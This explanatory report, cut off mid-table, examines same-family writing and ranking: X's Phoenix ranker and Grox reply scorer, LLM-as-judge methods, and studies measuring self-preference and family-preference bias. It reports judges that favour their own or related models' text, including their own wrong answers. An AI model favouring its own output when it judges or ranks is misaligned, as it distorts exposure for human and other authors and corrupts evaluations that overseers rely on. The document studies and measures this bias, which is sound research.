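# When one AI model family both writes content and ranks it for distribution

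## How one model family comes to write content and also rank it

Large language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage one word or part of a word at a time. They now write posts, articles, adverts and job applications. They also help decide which texts people see by ordering social feeds, choosing the pages that a search assistant cites and sorting applicants for recruiters. Sometimes one model does both the writing and the ranking, or two closely related models split the work. The ranking model may then favour text that resembles its own output, whether or not that text is better.

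A model family is a set of models from the same developer with a shared origin, such as the same base model or much of the same training data. Alibaba's Qwen models are one family, and Meta's Llama models are another. The writer is the model that produces or rewrites content. The ranker is the model that orders, filters or selects content, which determines who sees it. When the writer and ranker come from the same family, the system is a same-family arrangement.

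### How a ranked feed works

No feed can score every post for every reader, so ranking systems work in stages. They gather candidate posts, remove the ineligible ones, score the rest, sort them by score and show the top ones.

X (2026) describes a typical ranking process in the README for the public code of its "For You" feed. When someone opens the feed, a component called Thunder fetches recent posts from the accounts that person follows. A second component searches the rest of the platform. It turns the person's history and each post into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and keeps the posts whose embeddings have the largest dot product with the person's. The dot product is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts the person has already seen. A model scores the remaining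 posts, and the highest-scoring ones appear in the feed after a final check for spam, gore and similar content.

An AI search engine follows much the same steps until the last one. It gathers pages that match a question, scores them for relevance, and passes a handful to a language model, which writes an answer and cites some of them. Pages that aren't passed to the model are effectively invisible to that reader.

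### Language models as judges

In the scoring stage, a language model can serve as a judge, which means it follows instructions to score texts or pick the better of two.

In the scored form, the judge gets one text and a set of criteria and returns a number. A hundred posts need only a hundred calls, but the scores tend to bunch together and leave many ties. In the pairwise form, the judge gets two texts and names the better one. This shows small differences more clearly, but comparing every pair among a hundred posts means 4,950 comparisons. The order of the two texts can also sway the answer, so careful users run each pair twice with the order swapped. To turn the results into a ranking, a system can count wins or fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength *s* so that the chance of text *i* beating text *j* is *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

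Engineers can also turn a language model into a ranker by adding a new output layer that scores each item, then training the whole network on records of what people clicked or watched. This ranker learns its standard of quality from those records, whereas a model prompted to judge items gets its standard from its training text and the instructions in its prompt.

### How close writer and ranker can be

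"The same AI" can mean several things, and not all of them are reasons to expect a ranker to favour the writer. The table lists these meanings from the closest tie between writer and ranker to the loosest. "Weights" are the numbers a network learns in training.

| What writer and ranker share | What this amounts to | One family? |
|---|---|---|
| The same weights | One trained model does both jobs under different instructions | Yes |
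| The same base model | Developers made both by further training of one original, say a chat version and a scoring version | Yes |
| Training data | Separate networks learned from much the same text | Yes, if they also share a developer |
| Architecture only | The same design, filled with separately learned weights | No |
| Company only | A common owner and nothing technical in common | No |

A language model writes by choosing words to which it assigns a high probability. If the ranker has the same weights, it will also assign a high probability to the writer's text. Much of this similarity should remain if the two models share only a base model. Shared training data is a weaker connection, and outsiders can rarely check for it because developers seldom publish what they trained on. A model that one developer trains on the output of another developer's model falls outside the definition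 of a family, though the two models may still resemble each other.

A model's architecture does not by itself make it prefer any text. Two networks of identical design would have no shared preferences if one learned from recipes and the other from chess games. Common ownership does give a company a commercial motive to promote its own model's output, and the company could do so with one hand-written rule. That would be ordinary self-dealing, and the evidence for it would be in the company's rules, not in the model's behaviour.

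### Phoenix, the ranker on X

X looks like the obvious example. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, publishes both the feed's code and the prompts for @grok, the bot that writes replies on X. Outside experts often describe the ranker as Grok, too. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the social scientist Gregor Wiedemann calls it a transformer-based ranking model named Grok. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), says a post's score now depends on Grok's prediction of how likely a user is to like and share it.

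X's ranker is Phoenix, a separate model from Grok. X calls it "Grok-based" because engineers ported its transformer code from the open release of Grok-1, a language model from 2023. (The transformer is the network design behind nearly all language models.) The README doesn't mention any transfer of Grok-1's learned weights. The small Phoenix model that X released for demonstration has two layers, so it could hardly contain the weights of Grok-1, which has 314 billion parameters. The live Phoenix is larger, but X has not disclosed by how much.

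Phoenix also learns from different data. It takes a user's history of likes, replies, shares and other actions, along with the candidate posts, and estimates the probability that the user will take each of a list of actions. According to X, the ranker looks up its embeddings through several hash functions. In such designs, hash functions turn an identifier into positions in a table of learned numbers, and the numbers at those positions represent the item. The README does not specify whether the ranker also receives the text of a post.

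The final score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the August release, lists the weights X published at the time. A like counts 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a share by copied link 20, while "Not interested" counts −43.2 and a report −234. If Phoenix gives a reader a 10% chance of liking a post, 1% of replying, 0.2% of copying the link and 0.005% of reporting it, multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.05, 0.05, 0.04 and −0.0117, for a score of about 0.128. The weights apply to predicted probabilities for one viewer, never to counts, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. X added a note the next day to correct some readers of the code who thought one report cancels 468 likes.

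Antipov reports that the system then multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the reader does not follow the account that posted it. Each additional post by the same author has its score halved again, down to a minimum of a quarter of the original score. A further step reorders the list so that neighbouring posts differ.

Phoenix and Grok share an architecture and an owner, but that does not make them a family by the definition above. *Grok in the Wild*, a 2026 study of the bot by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, reports that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, used data from X to train Grok, so both models learned from X. But Phoenix learned to predict who engages with what, while a language model learns to predict the words themselves, so the overlap is no obvious reason for Phoenix to rank Grok's writing higher. If Grok's posts drew many likes, Phoenix would promote them as it would anyone else's. IBTimes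 UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that X is working on better predictions of viewing time and completed reading, which are still predictions of what users do.

### Grox, where Grok does judge posts

Grox, a service that runs beside the ranker and classifies posts for spam, topic and policy violations, is the stronger candidate for a same-family arrangement. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, a developer's account of the May code, Aras found that Grox attaches several judgements to a post, including a quality score, a "slop" score and a field for whether Grok can edit the image. It also scores replies from 0 to 3, taking the surrounding conversation into account, which makes it a language-model judge in the scored form.

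Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled* (2026), a blogger's close reading of the August code release, traces the reply scorer to a small Grok 4 model, with a Grok 4.1 model as fallback. If the scorer gives a reply 0, the reply gets a ranking score of zero and, for most accounts, a label that can limit its reach. Grox may also use a model from outside the Grok family. Its classifier for coordinated spam refers to a model constant named after Gemma, Google's family of open models, but the blogger had not read the file that would show which model it loads.

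Grok also writes a lot on the platform. Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on it in the last week of August 2025, and over three months it answered about 62% of such requests. It makes images too, but only 0.1% of the replies from its own account included any media.

The filter before the coordinated-spam check skips the Grok bot's replies, but Onyx Digital Intelligence found no such exclusion in the filter for the 0-to-3 scorer. That filter admits a reply when either the author of the thread's first post or the person being answered has more than 15,000 followers. As far as this code shows, a Grok 4 model can therefore grade a reply that Grok wrote, which is a full but narrow case of one model family both writing and scoring content.

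The spam exemption is a rule that engineers wrote for a named account, and it lets Grok skip a check that apparently runs on another company's model. It is therefore evidence of X's policy, not of how Grok rates its own prose. The viewing figures don't suggest much of a push either. In Mei and colleagues' sample, half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, while the posts that began the conversations had a median of 39,304. But these figures cannot rule out favour, because the people who call on Grok have fewer followers than the people who wrote the original posts, and they do so a median of 7.8 hours later, when most of the audience has gone. The figures also exclude text that users draft with Grok and post under their own names.

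### What X has published and what it has kept back

X has released the code in instalments, each missing something needed to test for favouritism. The January 2026 version lacked the weights on each action, the training data and the trained model. Engadget notes that this was in one respect a step back from 2023, when X disclosed that a reply was worth 27 retweets. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the release gave a pretence of transparency and that real auditing was "not really possible at all".

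In May, X added an end-to-end pipeline, the two-layer demonstration model, and the code for Grox. But Aras found that the folders for Grox's prompts, settings, and models were missing. The part that assembles the feed did not compile because it called a helper module that X had left out.

The 13 August release went much further, adding the action weights, the visibility filters and the code that trains and serves Phoenix. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, described the release as the central ranking code that retrieves posts and arranges them for a given user. The company also began testing a tool that lets people look up labels limiting their reach, so they can judge for themselves "whether the system is fair", according to the statement carried by Social Media Today.

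X withheld the classifiers' prompts to make the system harder to game, according to a comment in the code. It also withheld the trained weights of the full-size Phoenix. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) points out that without them, nobody outside the company can confirm that the public code matches the live feed. The published numbers also keep changing. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of a release from late November or after, puts the weight on "not interested" at −55.72. It also describes a 30-day label called "llm slop" for AI-written replies under large accounts. If the label works as described, at least one part of the system works against machine-written text.

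Nothing in these releases shows X's systems favouring posts that Grok wrote, but such favouritism would be hard to detect from them. The direct test would compare the Grok judge's scores for a set of replies, some written by Grok and some not, with an unrelated model's scores for the same replies. Outsiders can't run this test because X publishes neither the prompt nor the Grok judge's scores.

### Netflix, AI search and résumés

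GenRec, a ranker that Netflix has tested on its own service, starts from a model that has already learned language, whereas Phoenix borrows only the design of language models. Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026) explain in *GenRec* that engineers first trained an open-source language model further on Netflix data, then trained it again for ranking. The model receives a member's viewing history, the context and title details as plain text, and scores the whole catalogue in a single pass.

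In offline tests, the new ranker beat the existing one by about 1.6% on mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct title), using roughly one fortieth as many labelled examples in the final stage of training. In a four-week trial on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, the company's main online measure rose by 0.006%. That gain is tiny, though it may be statistically meaningful at Netflix's scale, as Li and colleagues say.

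GenRec uses a language model to rank films and series made by studios. Using a language model to rank content therefore does not by itself create a same-family arrangement. One could still arise here if a related model wrote the synopses that the ranker takes in.

AI search is closer to the concern, since an assistant can cite articles that a model from its own family wrote. In résumé screening, the applicant chooses the writing model and the employer chooses the ranking model. If both pick the same popular model, nobody planned the overlap, and neither side may know about it. X, by contrast, controls both its writing and ranking models and could change either.

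### The argument in five premises

Closeness between writer and ranker does no harm by itself. The case against same-family arrangements depends on a chain of five premises, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Rankers built from language models favour text from their own model family.
2. This favour exceeds anything that the quality of the text would justify.
3. Ranking turns the favour into exposure, so that more people see the family's text and fewer see the rest.
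4. Exposure feeds back into what people and models write later, which makes the advantage grow or last.
5. Giving the writing and the ranking to separate, unrelated systems would reduce the harm.

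## Self-preference: when favouring one's own text is a bias

The writer and the judge are most closely related when a single model judges its own text. Researchers have studied this case more than any other, mainly because AI developers use language models to grade other language models, and a grader that favours its own text would distort the results.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text. It is a bias only when the quality of the text does not justify the preference. Suppose two models answer the same question, and one of them then compares the answers and picks its own. Its answer may be better. Or the judge may be unable to tell which is better and pick its own more or less by chance. Or it may favour the answer because of its source, when it would not have favoured an equally good answer from another model. The vote is the same in all three cases, so a count of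 how often models vote for themselves cannot establish favouritism.

The difference matters in practice for a ranker. A ranker that promotes its own text because the text is better is working as intended. One that guesses ranks poorly, but its mistakes don't necessarily favour its own text. The arrangement moves readers towards one writer at the expense of the rest only when the ranker favours text because of who wrote it.

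### How to measure it

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas that help to separate these cases. The judge, a large language model (LLM), compares its own answer with a reference model's answer to the same question. Before it outputs a vote, it assigns a probability to each possible vote, and the researchers record the probability of a vote for its own answer. They show each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities. The mean of these averages over all questions is the self-preference score, SP.

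They also need an independent verdict on which answer is better. For mathematics an answer key supplies it, for code a set of tests, and for most open-ended writing a majority vote of three language models that take no other part in the experiment. Task accuracy, Acc, is the share of questions on which the judge's answer beats the reference answer by this standard. Bias is the gap between the support a judge gives its own answers and the rate at which they deserve to win:

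Bias = SP − Acc

Splitting the questions into those the judge's answer should win and those it should lose shows where the gap comes from. LSP, for legitimate self-preference, is the judge's average support for its own answer when that answer is better. ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, is its average support for its own answer when that answer is worse. SP is then Acc · LSP + (1 − Acc) · ILSP, and subtracting Acc gives

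Bias = (1 − Acc) · ILSP − Acc · (1 − LSP)

The first product measures the undeserved support a judge gives its own answers when they are worse, and the second measures the support it fails to give them when they are better. Suppose a judge's answers are better on 60% of questions and worse on the rest, and it gives them an average support of 0.9 when they are better and 0.35 when they are worse. The first product is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14, the second is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the bias is the difference, 0.08.

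That 0.08 need not be favouritism. A judge that picks at random has an ILSP and an LSP of 0.5, so its bias is 0.5 − Acc. This gives a bias of 0.2 if its own answers deserve to win 30% of the time, and −0.2, an apparent bias against its own answers, if they deserve to win 70% of the time.

The formula needs a baseline, and the obvious one is how the same judge treats another model's bad answers. Roytburg and colleagues define self-preference bias as the probability that a judge favours its own inferior output minus the probability that it favours a similarly inferior output from another model. Suppose the judge in the example favours another model's equally wrong answers to the same questions with probability 0.31. Then only 0.04 of the 0.35 comes from the answers being its own, and favouritism contributes 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016 to the bias of 0.08.

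### The early evidence from news summaries

The first influential experiments had no such baseline. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They used "self" to mean only that the same underlying model had written the text, and did not claim that a model has any notion of itself.

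The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which come with human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised the same articles. The researchers then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person, and asked either which was better or which it had written. They also tested single summaries, asking the model to rate the quality from one to five or to answer yes or no on whether it had written the summary.

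In the pairwise tests, all three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly against the human ones. GPT-4 could identify its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. But the models were unreliable judges. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%, so Llama 2 was mostly choosing by position.

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether recognition drives preference by changing how well the models recognised their own summaries. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained them a little further) on examples from 500 articles, after which both models identified their own summaries more than 90% of the time. The models' preference for their own summaries also rose, and it increased roughly linearly with recognition across the fine-tuned models. Training on one collection of articles had the same effect when the models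 were tested on the other.

Fine-tuning itself might have produced this pattern, so the researchers trained further copies on unrelated tasks: picking the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the more readable one. They also trained copies to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. The recognition and preference scores of all these models fell on the same line. Panickssery and colleagues take this as evidence of a real link between recognition and preference. But training on any two-way choice could also change how firmly a model answers all such questions, which would make the two scores move together. They did find that fine-tuning for recognition made the models more confident in their pairwise answers.

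The researchers acknowledged that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes preference, and that they had no independent measure of which summary was better. They instead argued indirectly that some of the preference was undeserved. When two models judged the same pairs, each containing one summary from either model, their self-preference scores added up to more than 1. Both models must therefore have preferred their own summary in some of the same comparisons, where at least one of them was wrong.

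### Whether models recognise their own text

Later tests of self-recognition gave conflicting results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of whether models can detect their own internal states, reports that Davidson and colleagues used a different set of prompts and found no consistent self-recognition. The models chose the answer that seemed best, whoever had written it. Laine and colleagues got mixed results, with some models clearly above chance.

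Davidson's result complicates the interpretation of the 2024 experiment. If a model asked "which did you write?" picks the text it rates higher, the recognition and preference questions measure the same thing, so a strong correlation between them is unsurprising.

*Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether ten models could recognise their own writing. Asked whether they had written a given text, most scored below 90%, the score a model would get by always answering "no" if each of the ten had written an equal share. Most of them rarely answered "yes". In 2024, GPT-4 had also rarely answered "yes" when shown one summary at a time. When asked which of the ten had written a text, the models did little better than chance.

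These results may already be out of date. Newer models can identify an author from a single text, judging by the headline finding of *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026). A model also does not need to recognise its own text to favour it, since it could be responding to a familiar style.

### Tasks with checkable answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) supplies the missing measure of quality by using tasks with right or wrong answers. The tasks came from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge; and MBPP+, a set of programming tasks that can be checked by running the code. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of seven other models, ranging from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. The seven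 models were the same for every judge, so the results can be compared between judges.

Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it. The correlation was 0.80 on the mathematics problems, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on the programming tasks, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. The better models also voted for themselves more often, as they should if their answers were better. When exactly one of the two answers to a mathematics problem was right and Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own, it was correct 97% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models' preference for their own answers is mostly legitimate.

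The 97% is less reassuring than it seems, because a judge that always voted for itself without reading anything would score exactly the share of those problems it had answered correctly. That share is high anyway for a strong model compared mostly with weaker ones.

When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own wrong answer against an opponent's correct one, it still chose its own 86% of the time on the mathematics problems and 73% of the time on MMLU, although it chose its own answer in only 55% and 52% of all comparisons. On these two tests, more able models were more likely to choose their own wrong answer over a correct one. Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict lowered this rate, and it was lower still for models built for long reasoning.

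The 86% could come entirely from the judge's failure to recognise the correct solution, rather than from a preference for its own text, and the experiment's design doesn't rule this out. A strong model gets only the hard problems wrong, and whatever misled it while solving a problem is likely to mislead it again while judging the solutions.

### The 2026 re-test

Roytburg and colleagues added the missing baseline and reran four earlier sets of experiments, including both of those above. They covered 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. The datasets included mathematics, knowledge, code, news summaries, reading comprehension, German-to-English translation, general instructions (AlpacaEval) and questions that test truthfulness.

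For each question on which the judge's answer was worse than the reference answer, the researchers find other models whose answers were also worse than that reference. They ask the judge to compare each of these stand-ins, in place of its own answer, with the reference and record the probability that it votes for the stand-in, averaging the results if there are several. Subtracting this figure from the judge's support for its own worse answer leaves the excess that could be due to self-preference. A paired t-test checks whether the average excess is reliably above zero.

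Evaluator uncertainty, the judge's general difficulty in telling good answers from bad ones on these questions, accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The remaining bias was zero or negative in 44% of the experiments, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Measured self-preference fell by an average of 99% on the mathematics problems, 83% for translation, 79% for general instructions and 68% for truthfulness. MMLU was an exception among the tests with an answer key, as seven of its eleven judges still showed a significant bias.

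Results vary widely between judges. A judge that supported other models' bad answers more than its own has a negative excess, which counts as a drop of more than 100%. In the averages, these judges offset those with a large positive excess. Selected individual results from Roytburg and colleagues show both kinds.

| Judge | Test | Support for its own worse answers | Excess over other models' worse answers | Worse answers in the test |
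|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 points | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points | 58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 points | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | +22.9 points | 324 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval | 39.1% | +6.8 points | 2,038 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | −17.8 points | 59 |

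An excess of around 20 points is substantial. For Gemma-2-9B on general instructions, it makes up more than half of the support the judge gave its own worse answers. Correcting for the baseline also changed which judges look worst. On the programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest raw rates of support for its own wrong answers but the highest excess after the correction.

The summaries that had started the discussion showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own inferior summaries about 50% support, the level expected by chance, and gave other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more. This doesn't establish a bias against their own text, because the summaries substituted for GPT-4's came from later models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been closer in quality to the better summaries. Still, the result doesn't support the claim that these judges favoured summaries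 for being their own.

The re-test also weakens the case for reasoning as a remedy for self-preference. With the baseline in place, reasoning before the verdict lowered Llama-3.3-70B's excess on MMLU from 23.3 points to 9.7, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's excess on the mathematics problems from 9.4 points to 18.9. The 9.4-point figure is based on only 29 wrong answers.

### What the control can and cannot rule out

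The control accounts well for a judge's lack of ability. Both comparisons use the same question, judge and reference answer, so a judge that votes at random on hard questions will give its own bad answer and the stand-in equal support. Roytburg and colleagues also compared how undecided the judges were, using entropy, which is highest when a vote is split evenly and zero when it is certain. Judges that were undecided about their own bad answers were about equally undecided about the stand-ins, with a correlation of 0.85. But entropy does not show which side a vote favours. A judge that gives its own answer 70% support and the stand-in 30% has the same entropy both times, so this check cannot exclude favouritism.

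A harder problem is that a judge may agree with its own mistake. Suppose the right option in a multiple-choice question is A, the judge answered C and the stand-in answered B. If the judge still thinks C is correct, it will prefer its own answer to A, and may well prefer A to B. That produces an excess, but the cause is a false belief about the question. The judge would have supported anyone who answered C.

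Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by keeping only the stand-ins that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge. Averaged over the three tests with checkable answers, the excess for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 12.8 points to 7.9. It was also 7.9 when they used only the two stand-ins closest to it in overall ability. For Llama-3.3-70B, the excess depended heavily on the choice of stand-in. It was 13.5 points with stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer, but 2.1 points (standard error 3.2) with the two closest in ability. The evidence that the judge favours its own text is therefore stronger for Qwen2.5-72B than for Llama-3.3-70B.

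Matching is also less exact where quality comes in degrees. Two wrong answers to a sum are equally wrong, but two summaries can both lose to a third, one narrowly and the other badly. The judges and their stand-ins had similar win rates overall, which suggests they were about equally able. On the open-ended tasks, though, language models decided which answer was worse, and those models may share preferences unrelated to authorship.

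Measuring an excess of self-preference does not identify its cause. The judge might recognise its own text, favour its style, or lean towards wording to which it assigns a high probability, so the experiments in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) record that probability for every response. A result that loses statistical significance does not prove that the judge is unbiased, because strong models make few mistakes and the tests that matter most for them therefore rest on a few dozen answers.

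### Evidence from newer judges

The models in the re-test date mostly from 2024 or earlier. Two studies of newer ones find self-preference that is harder to explain away.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve judges to decide whether a single text met a single criterion, such as "no commas" or a particular test that a program must pass. A computer can check whether each decision is correct. The researchers measured how often a judge passed texts that had failed the criterion, then divided the rate for the judge's own texts by the rate for texts from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

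On programming tasks the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's figure is a ratio between two small error rates, because 97% of its verdicts were correct. Failures by a model that programs well may also be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often the twelve judges had assessed them correctly and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and zero in the easiest. Claude Sonnet's was above 1 in all four groups, while Qwen3-235B's was below 1 in three.

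The same study also came close to the matched control on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people. On criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own answers 1.46 times as often as Claude's. A majority vote of five judges decided what counted as a failure, which is a weaker standard than a computer check. Llama 4 Maverick was harsher on its own answers than on other models' answers in the same set, so not every language model favours its own text.

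Pombal and colleagues also asked nine judges whether they had written each text. On the programming tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own texts that they labelled as their own and 0.72 for those they did not. This fits the 2024 account but is open to the same objection, since a judge may label a text as its own because it rates it highly. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet did not lower their self-preference. Self-preference was markedly stronger when judges compared two texts side by side than when they checked or scored one at a time, which matters for anyone choosing between a pairwise ranker and one that scores each text separately.

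Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, worked with full rankings, the format closest to a feed. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. The researchers held the answer fixed and changed the judge:

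Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own judge

If the other judges rank an answer 4.2 on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, that model's bias is 1.2 places. The quality of the answer cancels out because all the judges rank the same text. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and barely changed when the scoring criteria were removed.

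Uncertainty could again explain the apparent bias of the two Qwen models. The panel ranked their answers near the bottom, and a judge that ranked at random would place them in the middle on average, which registers as a positive bias. Uncertainty cannot explain the result for Claude Opus 5, whose answers had an average rank of 1.89. Random ranking by its own judge would have pushed those answers down, but that judge placed them almost a full place higher than the others did.

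A model may favour its own text because it agrees with the opinions in it, which is not necessarily an error. A model that recommends a certain treatment when it writes will probably approve of that treatment when it judges, and it may be right where the other seven models are wrong. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their comparison with physicians' rankings, so their study shows that judges rate their own answers unusually highly, but not how much of that is error. Either way, when the writer and the ranker share an opinion, texts that express it rank higher and get more exposure.

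The results also depend heavily on how self-preference is measured. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, so it seems harsh on its own work, yet it ranked those answers 2.22 places higher. Only the order matters in a feed, and a judge that gives everything low marks can still rank its own work first.

### Telling the judge who wrote the text

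The judges discussed so far saw only the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a text's features from the effect of telling the judge who wrote it.

In the first experiment, ten models released in 2025 and 2026 each picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles, and repeated the exercise 30 times. The models wrote no prose, so their phrasing could not influence the judges. A simple classifier could still tell which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

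Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Most of the gap came from differences in quality. Kimi K2.6, which had the largest gap, also got some of the highest scores from nearly every other judge. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores, so their scores barely distinguished between selections. After excluding those two and adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points.

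The researchers then formed 40 pairs of selections for each judge. Each pair contained one of the judge's own selections and one of another model's, to which the judge had given nearly equal scores. They showed the judge every selection twice, one at a time, labelled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points on average, while its true source had no detectable effect. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, whether the label was true or false. Six judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work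 labelled as another model's.

A repeat with research proposals suggests that the effect is not limited to story ingredients, although it was smaller and less uniform. On a ten-point scale, labelling a proposal as the model's own raised its overall, novelty and excitement scores by about 0.2 points each and lowered its feasibility score by 0.1. Panickssery and colleagues saw an early sign of this effect in 2024, when swapping the source labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one of their two sets of articles.

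Real model names have a different effect from the words "your own". When Ansari and colleagues showed the name of each answer's author, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same 200 questions. One likely reason is that "your own" directly identifies the text as the judge's, whereas a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the judge connects the name with itself. Names also carry reputations. Hiding the names would not have reduced the bias in that experiment.

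On a public platform, a ranker's input may include an account name such as @grok, but will rarely include the words "you wrote this". X has not published the prompt for its Grok-based reply scorer, so outsiders cannot tell whether its input includes the author of a reply, or whether the scorer has any indication that Grok is its own name.

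## Favouring the same family, and favouring AI text in general

When a writer and a ranker come from the same model family, whether replacing the ranker would help depends on which of two preferences it has. Family preference is the extra support a judge gives to text from other models in its own family, compared with the support other judges give the same text. Source bias is a ranking model's tendency to place AI-written text above human-written text with the same meaning, whichever model wrote the AI text.

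Suppose a Qwen ranker picks Qwen-written posts over equally good human posts 70% of the time, and the site's operator swaps in a Llama ranker. If the 20 points above an even split were family preference, the figure falls to 50%. If they were source bias, it stays at 70%, because the Llama ranker likes AI text just as much. The operator can't tell which it is from the first ranker alone. That takes several rankers judging text from several families, and a way to split the results:

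support for writer *i* from judge *j* = μ + writerᵢ + judgeⱼ + γᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall average, the writer term is how well a model's text scores across all judges, and the judge term is how favourably one judge rates all the texts in the test. The last term, γ, is what remains for a particular pairing of writer and judge. Family preference is a positive γ when the two are from the same family. A general preference for AI text is part of the other terms, and a new ranker would have the same preference.

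### Four families judging one another

*Who Judges Matters* reports an experiment designed to isolate γ, using four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2, and Yi 1.5 from the Chinese company 01.AI. Each family had a larger and a smaller model, and no judge scored its own text. For each of 194 open-ended prompts, the four families' answers formed six pairs, and a judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, giving 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. An answer scored 1 if it won in both orders, 0 if it lost in both, and 0.5 if the verdicts were split.

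The natural way to look for bias in a judge is to compare its support for its own family with its support for the others. Each family appears in three of the six pairs, so a judge's average support scores for the four families always add up to 2. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers an average of 0.497, which leaves an average of (2 − 0.497) / 3 = 0.501 for the other three families. The difference is −0.004, so Yi looks unbiased. The same calculation for Qwen gives 0.620 − 0.460 = 0.160, which looks like a strong bias.

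But Qwen's answers were the strongest in the test and Yi's the weakest. A fair judge would also have put Qwen high and Yi low. If *b* is a family's strength as a writer, this comparison along the judge's row measures

4/3 × (*b* + γ)

The factor of 4/3 arises because the γ terms in a row sum to zero, so the other three average −γ/3. The *b* term is a problem because, across the four families, the row comparison had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of their answers, so it mostly measured how well each family wrote.

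The researchers solved this by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge, as Ansari and colleagues did with their medical rankings. Yi's answers scored 0.497 with the Yi judge and averaged 0.421 with the other three. The *b* cancels out, so the difference of 0.076 is 4/3 × γ. The Yi judge had favoured its own family's answers, but the weakness of those answers had hidden this.

| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift | Result of the row comparison |
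|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.076 | +0.160 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.034 | +0.056 |
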